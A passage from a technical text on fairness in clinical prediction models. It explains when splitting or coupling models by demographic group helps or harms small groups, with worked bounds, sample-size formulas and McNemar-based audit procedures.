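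*What Personal Information Improves LLM-Based Next-Location Prediction?* (Wang, Carroll and colleagues, 2026) tested a more capable model, GPT-5, on predicting which of 100 places residents of Shenzhen would visit next. Adding a person's age, gender, occupation and income to their travel history produced no detectable overall gain in 1,000 paired predictions. Replacing these details with another person's lowered accuracy by 5.4 percentage points. On average, then, people would lose accuracy by misreporting their details, but would gain no detectable accuracy by reporting them truthfully rather than withholding them. Travel history was much more useful, as six days of it raised accuracy from 5.6% to 18.5%.

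Demographic details seem to help in some medical uses. *Early Risk Prediction with Temporally and Contextually Grounded Clinical Language Processing* (2025) reports that LLM-based models predicted patients' risks better overall when the prompt included these details. The paper also tests how far one LLM relied on group membership alone by giving it a patient's race, ethnicity or gender without any clinical evidence. It concludes that the gains may come from unstable shortcuts about groups instead of evidence about the individual. A higher overall score is therefore weak evidence that every group benefits, whether the model is an LLM or a logistic regression.

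### Repairing a model for patients with kidney injury

A developer who finds that a coupled model harms a group doesn't have to discard it for everyone. Suriyakumar and colleagues examined a model that predicts whether critically ill patients with acute kidney injury will die. The data covered 2,066 patients on continuous renal replacement therapy, a slow form of dialysis, and about half of them died. The groups combined sex with race, recorded as white, black or other. The coupled model was a logistic regression with one-hot inputs.

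The table shows error rates on held-out patients. The pooled and separate figures come from the gains that Suriyakumar and colleagues report, with the pooled model taken as the baseline for every gain.

| Group | Pooled model | Coupled model | Group's own model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black women | 59.0% | 55.5% | 25.9% |
| White women | 23.9% | 21.9% | 21.9% |
| Other women | 27.0% | 20.4% | 17.9% |
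| Black men | 26.7% | 29.4% | 11.1% |
| White men | 30.0% | 21.9% | 26.3% |
| Other men | 23.4% | 25.3% | 22.1% |

The coupled model's overall error rate was 27.1%, 1.4 points lower than the pooled model's. But black men and men in the "other" group did significantly worse with it than with the pooled model. The simplest repair is to use the pooled model's predictions for those two groups and the coupled model's for everyone else. This satisfies rationality for all six groups and requires no further training, since the developer already needed the pooled model to detect the harm.

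Suriyakumar and colleagues also consider a more ambitious fix, which gives each group whichever of the three models is most accurate for it. White men would keep the coupled model, white women could use either the coupled model or their own, and the other four groups would get their own models. This more than halves the error rate for black women. Giving every group its own model would have raised the error rate for white men from 21.9% to 26.3%. Choosing among the three models doesn't guarantee envy-freeness, because they don't include the models trained for other groups.

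The gains in the table are probably larger than new patients would see. When a developer picks the model with the lowest error on a set of patients, part of its advantage on that set is luck. Luck has more effect in small groups, and a fifth of 2,066 patients is about 413, or 69 per group on average, so some groups must have been smaller. A developer should choose each group's model on one set of held-out patients and measure its accuracy on another.

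The best assignment also depends on the measure. For white men, the coupled model had the lowest error rate, but it improved AUC by only 0.006 over the pooled model. A model trained on white men alone improved AUC by 0.104 and was also better calibrated. A hospital would therefore choose the coupled model to make yes-or-no predictions for white men, and the model trained on them alone to rank them by risk.

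## How small samples make splitting harmful

A model trained on one group's data learns from fewer people than a pooled model does, so its predictions depend more on which people happened to be in the sample. Statisticians call this variance, or noise. If most people in the pooled data belong to other groups, the pooled model's predictions lean toward what is true of the majority, which is called bias. Splitting removes this bias but adds noise, and it harms a group if the added noise causes more error than the bias did.

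### The break-even point for an average

The trade is easiest to calculate for an average. Suppose a hospital wants to know the average blood pressure of a group that makes up n_g of its n patients, a share w = n_g/n. Readings vary around each group's true average with a standard deviation of σ, and the other patients' true average differs from this group's by δ. The hospital can average the group's own readings or everyone's. The expected squared errors are:

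- own average: σ²/n_g
- pooled average: (1 − w)²·δ² + σ²/n

The group's own average has no bias, and its noise shrinks as the group grows. The pooled average has less noise because n is larger than n_g. But a share 1 − w of its readings comes from people whose true average differs by δ, which biases the pooled average by (1 − w)·δ.

Splitting has the lower expected error if

σ²/n_g < (1 − w)²·δ² + σ²/n

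Since n = n_g/w, the last term equals w·σ²/n_g. Subtracting it from both sides leaves (1 − w)·σ²/n_g < (1 − w)²·δ², which simplifies to

δ > σ / √(n_g·(1 − w))

The break-even difference is about 0.145σ for a group of 50 among 1,000 patients and about 0.046σ for a group of 500 among 10,000. If σ is 15 mmHg, these are 2.2 and 0.7 mmHg. The table gives the typical error (the square root of the expected squared error) in mmHg.

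| True difference | Pooled, 50 of 1,000 | Own data, 50 people | Pooled, 500 of 10,000 | Own data, 500 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 2.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| 1 | 1.1 | 2.1 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 2.1 | 1.9 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 2.9 | 2.1 | 2.9 | 0.7 |
| 5 | 4.8 | 2.1 | 4.8 | 0.7 |

Collecting ten times as much data cuts the error of the group's own average by two thirds. It barely reduces the error of the pooled average once the groups differ by 2 mmHg or more, because the group is still 5% of the data and the bias is unchanged.

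The break-even difference is also the standard error of the difference between the two groups' averages, which is roughly how far an observed difference tends to be from the true one. A hospital near the break-even point therefore can't tell from its own data whether splitting or pooling is better. Waiting for a statistically significant difference favors pooling, since significance at the usual 5% level requires an observed difference of about two standard errors. With 50 patients and a true difference of 3 mmHg, splitting is better, but a test would detect the difference only about 28% of the time.

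The majority has the same break-even point as the small group but gains or loses much less from splitting. If b is the break-even difference, splitting lowers the expected squared error by (1 − w)²·(δ² − b²) for the small group and by w²·(δ² − b²) for everyone else. When the small group is 5% of the data, its gain or loss is 361 times the majority's.

### Hospitals of different sizes

In practice nobody knows δ. Donahue and Kleinberg (2020), in *Model-sharing Games*, treat it as random. They study hospitals that could combine their estimates without sharing patient data, an arrangement called federated learning. Each hospital knows how many patients it has but not how its true average compares with the others'. If all the hospitals have the same number of patients, pooling gives each a lower expected error as long as that number is below

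(variance of readings within a hospital) ÷ (variance of true averages between hospitals)

In their example the two variances are 10 and 1, so the threshold is 10 patients. The expected squared errors are:

| Patients per hospital | Alone | Two hospitals pooled | Three hospitals pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| 25 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.8 |

When groups differ in size, how much a group gains from pooling depends on which other groups are in the pool. Suppose two hospitals have 5 patients each and a third has 25. A small hospital's expected error is 2 if it uses only its own data, 1.72 if it pools with the large hospital, and 1.5 if it pools with the other small one. Pooling with the large hospital helps less because that hospital would supply five sixths of the data, so the pooled average would mostly reflect its patients. The large hospital's error barely changes, from 0.40 alone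 to 0.39 with one small partner and 0.41 with both.

These figures are averages over all the hospitals that might have been drawn. Donahue and Kleinberg point out that a hospital whose true average is far from the others' can have a much higher error than the calculation predicts. Similarly, a rule that is right for patient groups in general can still fail an unusual group, which is the kind that most needs its own model.

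### More weights, more noise

A predictive model has more to estimate than one average. For a linear regression with D weights, trained on n people whose features follow bell curves around zero, Donahue and Kleinberg give the expected squared error due to noise as

σ² · D/(n − D − 1)

This comes on top of the error that even a perfect model would make. In units of σ², it is:

| Weights | 50 people | 1,000 people |
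|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.001 |
| 10 | 0.26 | 0.01 |
| 20 | 0.69 | 0.02 |
| 40 | 4.44 | 0.04 |

If the features are distributed alike in both groups, a group of 50 in a dataset of 1,000 would gain from its own 20-weight regression only if the two groups' true regression lines typically differed by at least about 0.86σ. For a simple average, a difference of 0.145σ was enough. A difference that clearly justifies separate averages may therefore be far too small to justify separate models.

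A coupled model avoids most of this added error if its assumption is right. In *Representation Matters*, Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021) work out the case where two groups have the same weights and differ only in their starting level. Noise adds about σ²/n_g to the error for the starting level, which the model learns from that group alone, and roughly σ²·D/n for the shared weights, which it learns from both groups. For the group of 50 with 20 weights, the total is about 0.04σ², compared with 0.69σ² for a separate model.

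Even one extra input per group can make predictions for small groups noticeably less certain. *A decomposition of Fisher’s information to inform sample size* gives an example from clinical risk prediction. With 511 participants and no input for ethnicity, the uncertainty interval around a patient's estimated risk was on average 0.17 wide for both White and Asian patients. Adding ethnicity required five more weights, and a standard tool then recommended at least 795 participants. With 795 participants, the interval widths differed considerably between ethnic groups. These intervals measure noise but not bias, so the equal widths in the first model don't show that it served every group equally well. A model without ethnicity can give a precise but wrong risk for a small group.

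### A bound for classifiers trained on limited data

For classifiers there is no simple formula like the one for averages, because noise matters only when it moves a prediction across the cut-off. Wang and colleagues instead prove limits on the benefit of splitting after training on a finite sample. The benefit still compares true errors, but the models now minimize training error, so it can be negative. With probability at least 1 − α,

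benefit ≤ min_g D(g) + Ω
benefit ≥ ½ · max_g D(g) − TV − 3λ − Ω

where

Ω = 4 · √[(2V·ln(6m) + 2·ln(8/α)) ÷ m]

The terms are:

- D(g) is the share of group g's training examples on which the two groups' trained models disagree.
- TV is the total variation distance between the groups' features, as they appear in the training data.
- λ is the average of the two split models' training error rates.
- m is the number of people in the smaller group.
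- V is the VC dimension of the model class, a measure of its flexibility.

The VC dimension of a class is the largest number of people it can label in every possible way, for some choice of their features. For example, rules with a single cut-off that can predict yes either above or below it have a VC dimension of 2. They can label two people with different test results in all four ways, but with three people they can't predict yes for the lowest and highest results and no for the one between. Linear classifiers with d features and a constant term have a VC dimension of d + 1.

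The first three terms also appeared, in slightly different form, in the bounds for unlimited data. The new term, Ω, accounts for the possible gap between a model's training error and its true error. The table shows Ω for a VC dimension of 10 (nine features and an intercept) and 95% confidence.

| People in the smaller group | Ω |
|---|---|
| 100 | 4.70 |
| 1,000 | 1.72 |
| 10,000 | 0.61 |
| 100,000 | 0.21 |
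| 1,000,000 | 0.07 |

An error rate can't exceed 1, so with 1,000 people per group the bound doesn't rule out any possible value of the benefit. Ω falls below 0.1 only when each group has nearly half a million people.

A developer would need the lower bound to show that splitting helps, but this bound is weaker still. Half of D(g) is at most one half, so the bound can be positive only if Ω is below one half. Ω is that small only with more than 15,000 people in each group, even if the two models disagree about everyone and make no training mistakes. If the features are precise measurements, hardly any two people have identical values. The total variation distance between the two sets of training data is then close to 1, and the lower bound is negative however many people there are.

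The bound is so loose because it has to hold for every possible population and every model in the class at once. It still shows what the risk depends on. Ω depends on the size of the smaller group, so more data on the majority doesn't reduce it. Quadrupling the smaller group roughly halves Ω, and quadrupling the VC dimension roughly doubles it. But the bound can't show whether splitting is safe or harmful for a dataset of the size most hospitals have.

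Even with a tighter bound, the measured benefit of splitting can be positive when splitting harms a group, as an earlier example showed. If overfitting raises a small group's error rate from 10% to 15% while a large group's falls from 30% to 25%, the measured benefit is still 5 points.

### How many people a gain requires

Rationality and envy-freeness look at each group, so conditions based on them don't have this blind spot. Ustun and colleagues prove one for a class that contains a finite number of models, |H|. Let G be the number of groups, and let ε_g be the smallest margin in training error by which group g's own model beats the pooled model and every other group's model. With probability at least 1 − α, both conditions hold for new people if every ε_g is positive and every group satisfies

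n_g ≥ [64·ln|H| + 4·ln(2G²/α)] ÷ ε_g²

The artificial symptom data show how cautious the formula is. The class contains sixteen rules, and group B's own rule beats the alternatives by 33 percentage points. For 95% confidence, the formula requires about 1,780 members of group B, three times the 600 in the data. Yet if the true risks match the table, a new sample of 600 would have less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of reversing the best guess in any row. For group A, the theorem gives no answer at any sample size, because the group's own rule is identical to the pooled one and the margin is therefore zero. But switching to an identical rule can't harm anyone.

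The number of groups has little direct effect. Going from 2 groups to 12 adds about 14 to the numerator, while the sixteen rules alone contribute 177. Dividing people more finely is harmful mainly because it leaves fewer of them in each group.

Suriyakumar and colleagues give a version that uses the VC dimension and therefore covers infinite classes, such as all linear classifiers. A group's gain over the pooled model carries over to new people with probability at least 1 − α if

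n_g ≥ [4V·ln(2n_g/V + 1) + ln(8/α)] ÷ ε_g²

Here ε_g is the gain over the pooled model on the training data. For envy-freeness, it is the smallest gain over the predictions for any other group, and the 8 becomes 8 times the number of groups. Since n_g is on both sides, a developer has to solve for it numerically. With a VC dimension of 10 and 95% confidence, the condition for rationality gives:

| Gain on training data | People needed in the group |
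|---|---|
| 30 points | 2,900 |
| 20 points | 7,400 |
| 10 points | 36,000 |
| 5 points | 169,000 |
| 2 points | 1.26 million |

Halving the gain to be certified more than quadruples the number of people required. In the sleep apnea data, adding age and sex lowered the training error for women under 30 by 11.3 points. With that study's 26 features, the condition requires more than 70,000 such women to certify a gain of that size, but the data included only 48. Even the largest of the six clinical datasets, with 25,366 patients in six groups, is too small to certify a gain of 20 points for any group, although separate models lowered the overall error rate on its held-out patients.

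These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so a group that fails them may still benefit from its own model. However, a gain on the training data is not in itself evidence of a benefit, because some gain is expected there even if the groups don't differ at all. Much of the required sample size comes from using the same people to choose a model and to judge it, which a developer can avoid by judging it on other people.

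### Whether more of a group's own data helps

The theory leaves open how much a real group's accuracy depends on its own data and how much on everyone's. Rolf and colleagues tried to measure this in 2021 by training models on many subsets of five datasets and fitting a curve to each group's loss:

loss in group g ≈ a·n_g^(−p) + b·n^(−q) + c

The first term shrinks as the group's own data grow, the second shrinks as the whole dataset grows, and c is a floor that more data can't lower. For split models, b is zero because each model is trained only on its own group's data. If groups are irrelevant to the prediction and the model class reflects that, a is zero.

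In the fits, the relative importance of a group's own data and the total amount of data varied widely. For skin lesions, patients aged 55 or over benefited almost entirely from images of their own age group, while younger patients benefited from images of both groups. For predicting book ratings, course completion and income, the total amount of data mattered more. Gains could also be slow. The older patients' loss, measured as 1 minus the AUC, fell in proportion to n_g^(−0.20), so halving it would take 32 times as many images of older patients.

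Suppose the curve has the same a and p for all groups, with p equal to 1, and one group is 10% of the population. The training set with the lowest loss over the whole population then takes 25% of its examples from that group, because an extra example reduces loss more in a group with few examples. A developer who cares only about overall accuracy would therefore still collect more than a proportional share of minority data.

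However, Rolf and colleagues warn against reading the fitted numbers too literally, and it would be unwise to plan a dataset from them. They simulated a developer who fits the curve to a pilot sample of 5,000 book reviews and uses it to choose the best mix of two genres for 40,000 more. Over ten pilot samples, the recommended share of one genre ranged from nearly zero to 82%.

*When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* (December 2025) replaces the curve with a simpler measure, the slope of a straight line. It fine-tunes models on a fixed number of examples, varies one group's share of them from 0% to 100%, and fits a line to that group's accuracy. The slopes range from 0 to 0.14, meaning that raising the group's share from 0% to 100% increases its accuracy by 0 to 14 percentage points.

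Three common explanations did not predict which groups would benefit. Groups did not consistently gain more when they were scarce in the earlier training data, when the model had started out less accurate for them, or when they had very unequal numbers of positive and negative cases. In the chest X-ray data, for example, patients with support devices made up less than 20% of the earlier training data, yet the model's loss on them did not fall as their share of the fine-tuning data rose.

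How far apart the groups were inside the model was a better predictor. A neural network converts each image into a list of numbers before making its prediction, and the study measured the distance between two groups' lists among people with the same label. When the distance was small, a group's share of the data hardly affected its accuracy. A theorem in the paper supports this for models whose internal representation stays fixed. For instance, if the total variation distance is at most 0.02 and changing the groups' shares of the data alters overall accuracy by 1 point, no group's accuracy can change by more than 5 points.

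This condition requires people with the same diagnosis to have similar features in both groups. If the disease is also about equally common in both, the same features imply about the same risk in each group, so separate models can improve little on a pooled one. The condition differs from overlap between the groups' input distributions, which made splitting more valuable in the earlier analysis.

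For a group with a slope of zero, other people's images are as useful as its own, so splitting throws away useful data. A positive slope is weaker evidence for splitting, because the experiments kept the total number of examples constant by replacing other people's examples with the group's own. A hospital that splits its data loses the other examples without gaining any to replace them. Estimates of the separation are also noisy for small groups and tend to be too high, which would make a small group's own data look more important than they are.

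### Recent comparisons of men's and women's models

Direct comparisons on medical data have mostly been too small to settle the question. Jamalinia, Targher and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence predicts sex-specific risk of metabolic dysfunction-associated steatotic liver disease*, trained models to detect a common form of fatty liver disease from routine clinical data. They had 127 men and 185 women for training, and 55 men and 79 women for testing. They tried eight methods on the whole dataset and on each sex. The AUCs of the best models were:

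| Prediction | Everyone's model | Men's model | Women's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the disease is present | 0.769 | 0.793 | 0.681 |
| How severe it is | 0.761 | 0.723 | 0.718 |

The men's model scored higher than the combined model at detecting the disease, and the women's model scored lower. But the combined model's score covers both sexes, and it may have been just as poor for women, in which case splitting did them no harm. Sample size probably doesn't explain the gap between the sexes, since the women's model had more training data. Jamalinia and colleagues suggest that routine clinical measurements are less informative for women, and a separate model trained on the same measurements can't fix that. The differences may also be partly due to chance. The 95% interval for the men's AUC runs from 0.68 to 0.90, and choosing the best of eight methods by their scores on 55 men favors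 methods that scored well by chance.

In the aneurysm study by Kerr and colleagues, replacing the general model with a separate model for each sex raised the average AUC from 0.72 to 0.82 for men and from 0.80 to 0.87 for women. If the general model were biased toward the majority, women should have gained more. Men were 70% of the patients, so the general model should already have suited them fairly well, and the formula for averages would give women more than five times the men's gain. AUC doesn't behave exactly like squared error, but the pattern suggests that something other than the removal of bias contributed, such as chance or differences in how well each model was tuned. Noise was large, as the women's model had an AUC of 0.95 on one split and 0.82 on another.

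*Development and external validation of a short prognostic screening instrument for PTSD* reports the worst result for a separate model. On data from outside the original source, the women's decision tree identified none of the women who developed the disorder, and a second algorithm trained on women identified 3% of them. The combined version of the second algorithm found 68% of cases across both sexes. A difference between the original and outside populations is a likelier cause than the small number of women in the training data. A model that had overfitted its small sample should also have done badly on held-back patients from the original source, but the sex-specific models did very well on them. If so, training on more women from the original source would not have prevented the failure.

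## Testing whether a group is worse off

A small group's training data rarely show whether a model trained only on that group will be more accurate on new people than the pooled model, because proving that a gain in training carries over takes far more data than most hospitals have. A developer can test this directly with less data by running both finished models on members of the group who were not in either model's training data and counting each model's mistakes.

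### The procedure

An audit of split models has five steps:

1. Choose the groups, the measure of error and the smallest difference that matters.
2. Hold out data that played no part in training the models.
3. Run the pooled model and each group's own model on the same held-out members of that group.
4. Test whether chance could easily explain the difference.
5. Correct for the number of groups.

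The auditor has to choose groups and measures before seeing any results. Someone who tries enough combinations will usually find one that makes a model look harmful, and another that makes it look harmless.

*KAISEN* (Roy, Girmachew and Chavan, 2026), a study of audit methods for clinical models, matches the measure to three hospital uses. For alerts about sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) and readmission predictions, it prioritizes the share of ill patients whom the model misses. For a predicted risk of death, which doctors may use in discussions with families, it prioritizes calibration. The measure also affects how much data the audit needs. Only ill patients count toward missed cases, so a group with 500 held-out members, 50 of them ill, has an effective sample of 50.

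The smallest difference that matters depends on what people have to do or disclose for the model. Cornelis and colleagues give the example of a mental health assessment. It takes time and covers sensitive matters, so it may be worth requiring only if it improves diagnosis by at least a few points. They advise choosing the threshold based on what matters in practice, even though a larger one is easier to test.

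Held-out data become less reliable once a developer has used them to choose between models, as probably happened in the kidney-injury audit. Ustun and colleagues therefore reserve a quarter of each dataset for the final evaluation and a third of the training data for deciding which candidate models to discard.

### An exact McNemar test

For error rates, Ustun and colleagues use an exact version of McNemar's test, which compares two classifiers on the same people. Suppose a group has 500 held-out members, with these invented results:

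| | Own model right | Own model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled model right | 385 | 30 |
| Pooled model wrong | 15 | 70 |

The pooled model misclassifies 85 people, or 17%, and the group's own model misclassifies 100, or 20%. Splitting has made the group's predictions 3 percentage points less accurate on these people.

The test ignores the 455 people on whom both models are right or both are wrong, since they don't favor either model. That leaves 45. If the two models were equally accurate for the group as a whole, each of the 45 would be as likely to favor one model as the other, like the toss of a coin. The p-value is the probability that at least 30 of 45 tosses come up heads:

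p = [C(45, 30) + C(45, 31) + … + C(45, 45)] ÷ 2^45 ≈ 0.018

Here C(45, k) is the number of ways to choose k people from 45. The test is one-sided because the auditor wants to know only whether the group's own model is worse.

Using the same people for both models makes the test much more sensitive. If the hospital had tested the models on two separate samples of 500 and found the same error rates, the p-value would have been about 0.11. The gain in sensitivity comes from the models agreeing about most people. With more disagreement, the same 3-point loss is weaker evidence:

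| Right only with pooled model | Right only with own model | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0 | 0.00003 |
| 30 | 15 | 0.018 |
| 60 | 45 | 0.09 |
| 100 | 85 | 0.15 |

An auditor should therefore report both counts. Error rates alone don't give a reader enough information to repeat the test.

Now suppose that this group is one of 12, as in the largest set of groups that Ustun and colleagues studied. They test at a significance level of 10%. If splitting made no difference to anyone, testing 12 separate groups at that level would give up to a 72% chance of at least one false alarm. The Bonferroni correction divides the level by the number of tests, so the threshold becomes 0.10/12, or about 0.0083. The p-value of 0.018 is above that, so the audit doesn't establish harm, although it would have if this had been the only group. If one of the 15 people had favored the pooled model instead, the count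 would have been 31 to 14 and the p-value 0.0080, just low enough to establish harm.

Checking envy-freeness as well requires even stronger evidence. With 12 groups, each with its own model, there are 132 comparisons between a group's own model and another group's, on top of the 12 with the pooled model. The threshold falls to 0.0007, and a split of 34 to 11 would be needed to show harm.

McNemar's test works only for measures based on right and wrong answers. For AUC or calibration, Suriyakumar and colleagues recommend a bootstrap test. The auditor randomly draws a sample of the same size from the held-out group, with replacement, and recomputes the difference between the two models. Repeating this several thousand times shows how much that difference varies by chance.

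### Presuming no harm or requiring proof of gain

In the notation used earlier, with h_g as the group's own model and h_0 as the pooled one, Ustun and colleagues test

H0: R_g(h_g) ≤ R_g(h_0)
HA: R_g(h_g) > R_g(h_0)

The null hypothesis, H0, is that the group's own model is at least as accurate. The auditor rejects it only if there is strong evidence for the alternative hypothesis, HA, so the split model passes unless it is shown to do harm. Suriyakumar and colleagues describe the same test in words, but the inequalities in their printed formulas are reversed, so anyone who copied the formulas would be testing for a gain instead of harm.

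A test for a gain is a reasonable alternative. Its null hypothesis is that the group's own model is no better than the pooled model, which is kept unless there is strong evidence of improvement. The table compares the two approaches for four of the 12 groups in an invented audit, with a threshold of 0.0083.

| Held-out members | Right only with pooled | Right only with own | Change in error rate (points) | Presuming no harm | Requiring proof of gain |
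|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 30 | 15 | +3.0 | own model | pooled model |
| 500 | 20 | 25 | −1.0 | own model | pooled model |
| 500 | 13 | 32 | −3.8 | own model | own model |
| 20 | 6 | 0 | +30.0 | own model | pooled model |

The two approaches agree only about the third group, where the evidence of a gain is strong. For the other groups, the result depends on the presumption.

The most worrying case is the last row, where the group's own model misclassifies six people whom the pooled model classifies correctly, and the reverse never happens. The group's model has an error rate 30 percentage points higher, but it still passes because the p-value is 1/64, or 0.016. With this threshold, an audit can't find harm in any group unless the models disagree about at least seven of its members. A presumption of no harm therefore gives the least protection to the smallest groups, which are also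 the most likely to suffer from overfitting.

Correcting for multiple groups makes this worse. When the null hypothesis is that the model is harmless, the correction reduces false alarms but causes the test to miss more real harms. Dividing the population into more groups therefore makes harm harder to prove for each one. Requiring proof of gain reverses the effect, because the correction then reduces the chance of adopting a model that doesn't help. An auditor who wants to claim only that all 12 groups gain doesn't need a correction, since every group must pass its own test.

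Ustun and colleagues call their presumption optimistic. They justify it by noting that their models already satisfy rationality and envy-freeness on the training data, but an overfitted model would satisfy both conditions there too. They suggest inverting the test when the groups might not differ at all, in which case splitting could only add noise.

The paper's results show how much the presumption matters. Its main method had no detectable violations on the test data for any of five datasets. But the sleep apnea test set had about 754 people in six groups, or roughly 126 per group. If two models disagreed about 19 of those 126 people, a group's own model would have to be 5.6 points worse before a test at the 10% level flagged it, so smaller losses could go undetected.

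Suriyakumar and colleagues say the choice depends on the task. For some tasks, they would look for a new model only after finding a significant violation, and for others they would require a significant gain before using group membership. Requiring proof of a gain is the better default when a hospital is about to replace an adequate pooled model, or when patients have to disclose something sensitive. The presumption of no harm is easier to defend when independent evidence suggests that the pooled model is wrong for the group, such as a known difference in how the disease presents.

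### The smallest gain in any group

An auditor with many groups may want a single figure. Monteiro Paes, Long and colleagues (2022), in *On the Epistemic Limits of Personalized Prediction*, propose the benefit of personalization, the smallest gain that any group gets:

γ = min over groups g of [R_g(h_0) − R_g(h_g)]

The benefit of personalization can be measured for any model that uses group membership, including coupled models, and it is negative if personalization makes any group worse off. In an example with census data, a model predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000. Adding sex, race and immigration status lowered the overall error rate on 24,720 held-out people from 19.5% to 19.3%, but raised it from 21.6% to 24.4% for a group of 667 non-white men with the same immigration status. The estimated benefit of personalization is therefore −2.8 percentage points.

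Estimates of γ tend to be too low, because taking the minimum favors groups whose estimated gains are low by chance. If there are 12 groups of 500 people, the models give different predictions for 9% of people, and splitting doesn't change any group's true error, the lowest of the 12 estimated gains will still be about −2.2 percentage points on average. A negative estimate is therefore a reason to test that group on new data, but it doesn't by itself show harm.

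To test γ, Monteiro Paes and colleagues compare two hypotheses. Under one, at least one group loses. Under the other, every group gains at least ε, the smallest gain that matters. An auditor can make two kinds of error: approving a model that makes some group worse off, or rejecting one that gives every group the required gain. For d groups of m people each, they prove that the worst-case sum of the two error rates is at least

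1 − (1 + 4ε²)^(m/2) ÷ √d

The main text defines the probability of error as half this sum, but the supplement's proof bounds the sum itself. A value of 50% therefore corresponds to an average error rate of 25%.

The bound rises abruptly as attributes are added. With a required gain of 1 point and a sample of 8 billion people, roughly the world's population, it is about 13% for 18 yes-or-no attributes and 97% for 19. Nineteen attributes define 524,288 groups of about 15,000 people each. The proof compares a population in which no group loses with one in which a single randomly chosen group does. To tell them apart, an auditor has to detect that group without knowing which of the half million it is.

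The limit is much lower for medical datasets. With 50,000 people and a required gain of 1 point, it is three yes-or-no attributes. Monteiro Paes and colleagues note that many algorithms in medicine use more. Their calculation is for groups of equal size, which is the best case, because harm is harder to detect in a group that is smaller than the rest.

### How many people each group needs

Cornelis and colleagues tighten this bound and turn it into a minimum group size. For k yes-or-no attributes, a required gain of ε and a limit v on the average of the two error rates, each group needs at least

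m = ln(4 · 2^k · (1 − 2v)² + 1) ÷ ln(1 + ε²)

Two binary attributes, such as sex and whether someone is over 60, produce four groups. For v = 25%, the numerator is ln 5, or about 1.61. Detecting a 1-point gain then requires 1.61 ÷ 0.0001, or about 16,100 people per group, while detecting a 5-point gain requires about 645. The table gives other cases with the same error limit.

| Yes-or-no attributes | Groups | People per group, 5-point gain | People per group, 1-point gain | Total people, 1-point gain |
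|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 440 | 11,000 | 22,000 |
| 2 | 4 | 645 | 16,100 | 64,400 |
| 3 | 8 | 880 | 22,000 | 176,000 |
| 4 | 16 | 1,135 | 28,300 | 453,000 |

By this formula, 50,000 people are enough for only one attribute, not three, when the required gain is 1 point. With two attributes, each group would have 12,500 people, fewer than the 16,100 required.

These sizes are necessary for a reliable test but don't guarantee one. With fewer people, every test has an average error rate above 25% for some population. Even 25% is a lenient limit, since tossing a coin would give an error rate of 50%.

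These sample sizes are also necessary only for a test that has to work for any population. In the hardest case for yes-or-no predictions, exactly one of the two models is right about each person, so the models never agree, but real models agree about most people. An auditor can use the actual pattern of disagreement in Cornelis and colleagues' general theorem. If the models disagree about 9% of people, as in the McNemar example, the minimum sample size for detecting a 1-point gain with four groups falls from 16,100 to about 1,450.

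A McNemar test needs several times that minimum. With 9% disagreement and a threshold of 0.10/4, the auditor would need about 7,100 members of a group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true 1-point difference. Larger differences take fewer people to detect. In the audit of 12 groups, a test on 500 people would detect a true 3-point loss only about 40% of the time, and a test on 1,100 people would detect it about 80% of the time.

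### Predicting length of stay in intensive care

Cornelis and colleagues apply their method to the MIMIC-III models described earlier, with and without age and race. They set the smallest gain that matters at 0.2 points and the error limit at 25%. The estimated benefit of personalization is −2.16 points, which means an estimated loss of 2.16 points for younger non-white patients.

For a gain as small as 0.2 points, the bound on the average error rate is above 40%, and the formula gives about 49% with the four group sizes. Cornelis and colleagues conclude that a hospital would probably keep the model that doesn't use age and race.

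That is a sensible decision, but the roughly 15 extra mistakes among the 696 younger non-white patients may still be enough to establish harm. Whether they are significant depends on how often the two models disagreed. If exactly one model was right about 35 of these patients, the split was 25 to 10 and the p-value is about 0.008. If it was 71 patients, the split was 43 to 28 and the p-value is about 0.05. With a threshold of 0.10/4, or 0.025, only the first result would establish harm. We can't tell from the published error rates which is closer to the truth.

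For predictions of length of stay in days, all four groups gained. The smallest gain in squared error was 0.0021, just above the required 0.002, and the bound on the average error rate was below 5%. One reason for the contrast with yes-or-no predictions is that a prediction in days can improve slightly for each patient, whereas a yes-or-no prediction can improve only by changing from wrong to right.

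Cornelis and colleagues reject the hypothesis of no gain here because the estimate exceeds the requirement, but their rule makes no allowance for sampling error. If the true smallest gain were exactly the required 0.002, the estimate would fall below it at least about half the time, and the rule would then miss a gain that met the requirement. A bound below 5% means that a reliable test may exist, but it doesn't show that this rule is reliable. An estimate that exceeds the requirement by 0.0001 is weak evidence that every group gains by the required amount.

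They also measured the quality of the models' explanations by checking whether the features an explanation singles out are enough to reproduce the prediction. This measure had by far the largest apparent gain, at least 0.19 in every group. The bound on its error rate was still above 40%, because the gain varied so much from patient to patient.

### Group sizes in recent clinical audits

Roy and colleagues generated artificial records for 16 diseases, with 12,000 patients each, and divided the patients by 15 characteristics, such as income and insurance, and three combinations of them. This produced 78 groups. The median group had 308 held-out patients, 54 groups had fewer than 500, and the smallest group, uninsured Black patients, had 30. These group sizes are simulated, but 12,000 patients is a realistic number for one hospital's dataset.

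The paper says an auditor needs roughly 8,000 patients per group for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point gap in error rates between two groups. But its table gives a power of 73% at 8,000 and 88% at 12,000, so the requirement is closer to 10,000. Another column lists the smallest detectable gap with 1,000 patients per group as 4.6 points, although the power to detect a 5-point gap at that size is 15%. These two figures can't both be right for the same test. The power figures are safer for planning because they require more patients.

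Neither set of figures applies directly to comparing two models within one group, which takes fewer people because both models are tested on the same patients. But a group of 308 is still small. If the two models disagreed about 28 of its members and the auditor corrected for all 78 groups, the group's own model would have to be nearly 6 points worse to fail the test.

Evidence from real patients supports this. Adu Bonsu (2026), in *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity in clinical AI*, compared two models that predict death in intensive care, a random forest and a logistic regression, within 158 groups. The test set had 50,650 admissions from two large databases. Of the 156 groups where the calculation was possible, 57 had enough patients for an adequately powered comparison of AUC. These 57 included 75% of the groups defined by one characteristic,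 31% of those defined by two, and none of those defined by three.

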